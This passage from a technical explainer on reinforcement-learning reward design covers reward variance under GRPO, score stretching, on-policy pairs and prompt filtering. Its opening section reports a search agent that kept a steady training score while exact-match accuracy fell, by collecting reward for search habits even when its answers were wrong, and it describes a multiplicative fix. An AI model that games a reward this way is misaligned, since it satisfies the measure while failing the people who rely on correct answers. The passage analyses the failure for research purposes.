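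A graded reward can also stay steady while a policy gets worse. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching for information. Its main reward was F1, a measure of word overlap. If the right answer is "Paris", "Paris, France" earns 0.67, although it fails an exact-match test. Four other terms rewarded the agent for basing its answers on what it had found and penalised excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score stayed at about 0.50.

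Partial credit for the answer was only one part of this reward, so it can't take all the blame. Verma attributes the failure to adding the terms together, which let the agent earn points for good search habits even when its answer was wrong. The repair was

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the other terms),

so the other terms count for nothing when F1 is zero. But Verma also reports that training on F1 alone led to collapse and excessive searching.

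### Stretching the scores

The simplest remedy for narrow scores is to multiply them all by a constant, but in preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this did not change the overall pattern of their results. Multiplying the scores by 10 turns a real gap of 0.01 into 0.1, but it does the same to a random error of 0.01, so the gap is no easier to detect. If the reward model has given a good answer and a mediocre one exactly the same score, multiplication cannot separate them. Under GRPO, multiplying the scores has practically no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the constant.

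Rescaling the scores helps when their scale is the only problem, for example when mixup has shrunk them all by the same factor. If the reward model never learned to tell two answers apart, it needs new information about them.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, propose a more elaborate way to stretch the scores. For each group of answers, they choose new scores with the largest possible variance while keeping the same average, limits and order, except that ties are allowed. They report that this makes GRPO training considerably more efficient.

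But the new scores preserve few of the intermediate grades, such as 0.6 and 0.7, that a developer might have created. Yang and colleagues prove that the solution has at most three different values: the maximum, the minimum and one value in between. If the limits are 0 and 1 and the five explanations are equally likely, their scores become 1, 1, 0.49, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.00014 to 0.20, but the explanation that wrongly calls the sentences contradictory now ties with the one about penguins.

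Razin and colleagues suggest requiring larger margins when training the reward model, but they didn't test this. Like the margin losses described earlier, this would push scores apart without determining how far apart they should be. Larger margins between blends might also have no effect on the scores of the policy's answers, if the reward model separates the blends by traces of mixing that natural answers lack.

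### Comparing the policy's own answers

Training on pairs of the policy's own answers gives the reward model new information. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, replacing all the dataset's pairs with on-policy pairs doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, and raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%. However, accuracy on the dataset's answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. With 75% on-policy pairs, the reward model had almost all of the extra variance and was still 73.2% accurate on the dataset's answers, so a mixture seems better.

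These pairs need a judge, and this experiment used ArmoRM. Blending two of the policy's answers wouldn't remove that need, because without a judge the developer wouldn't know which endpoint was the good one. The policy also changes as it trains, so pairs from the starting policy gradually become less relevant.

### Dropping prompts with little spread

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and train only on prompts where its scores vary. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes two ways to do this, either filtering out prompts with very high or very low pass rates or sampling prompts in proportion to their reward variance. Sun and colleagues also recommend dropping low-variance prompts.

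Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by variance and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. Suppose the share is 90% and five prompts have variances of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.40. The first three add up to 0.35, less than the required 0.36, so the method keeps the first four. They report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding, along with reasoning that depended more on the problem.

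Filtering out prompts with a narrow spread of scores reduces the influence of regularization and, under GRPO, avoids magnifying the smallest differences. But it doesn't separate real variation from noise, so a prompt with erratic scores may rank near the top. Dropping a prompt loses little if its answers are about equally good, but if the reward model fails to distinguish them, the policy loses a chance to improve.
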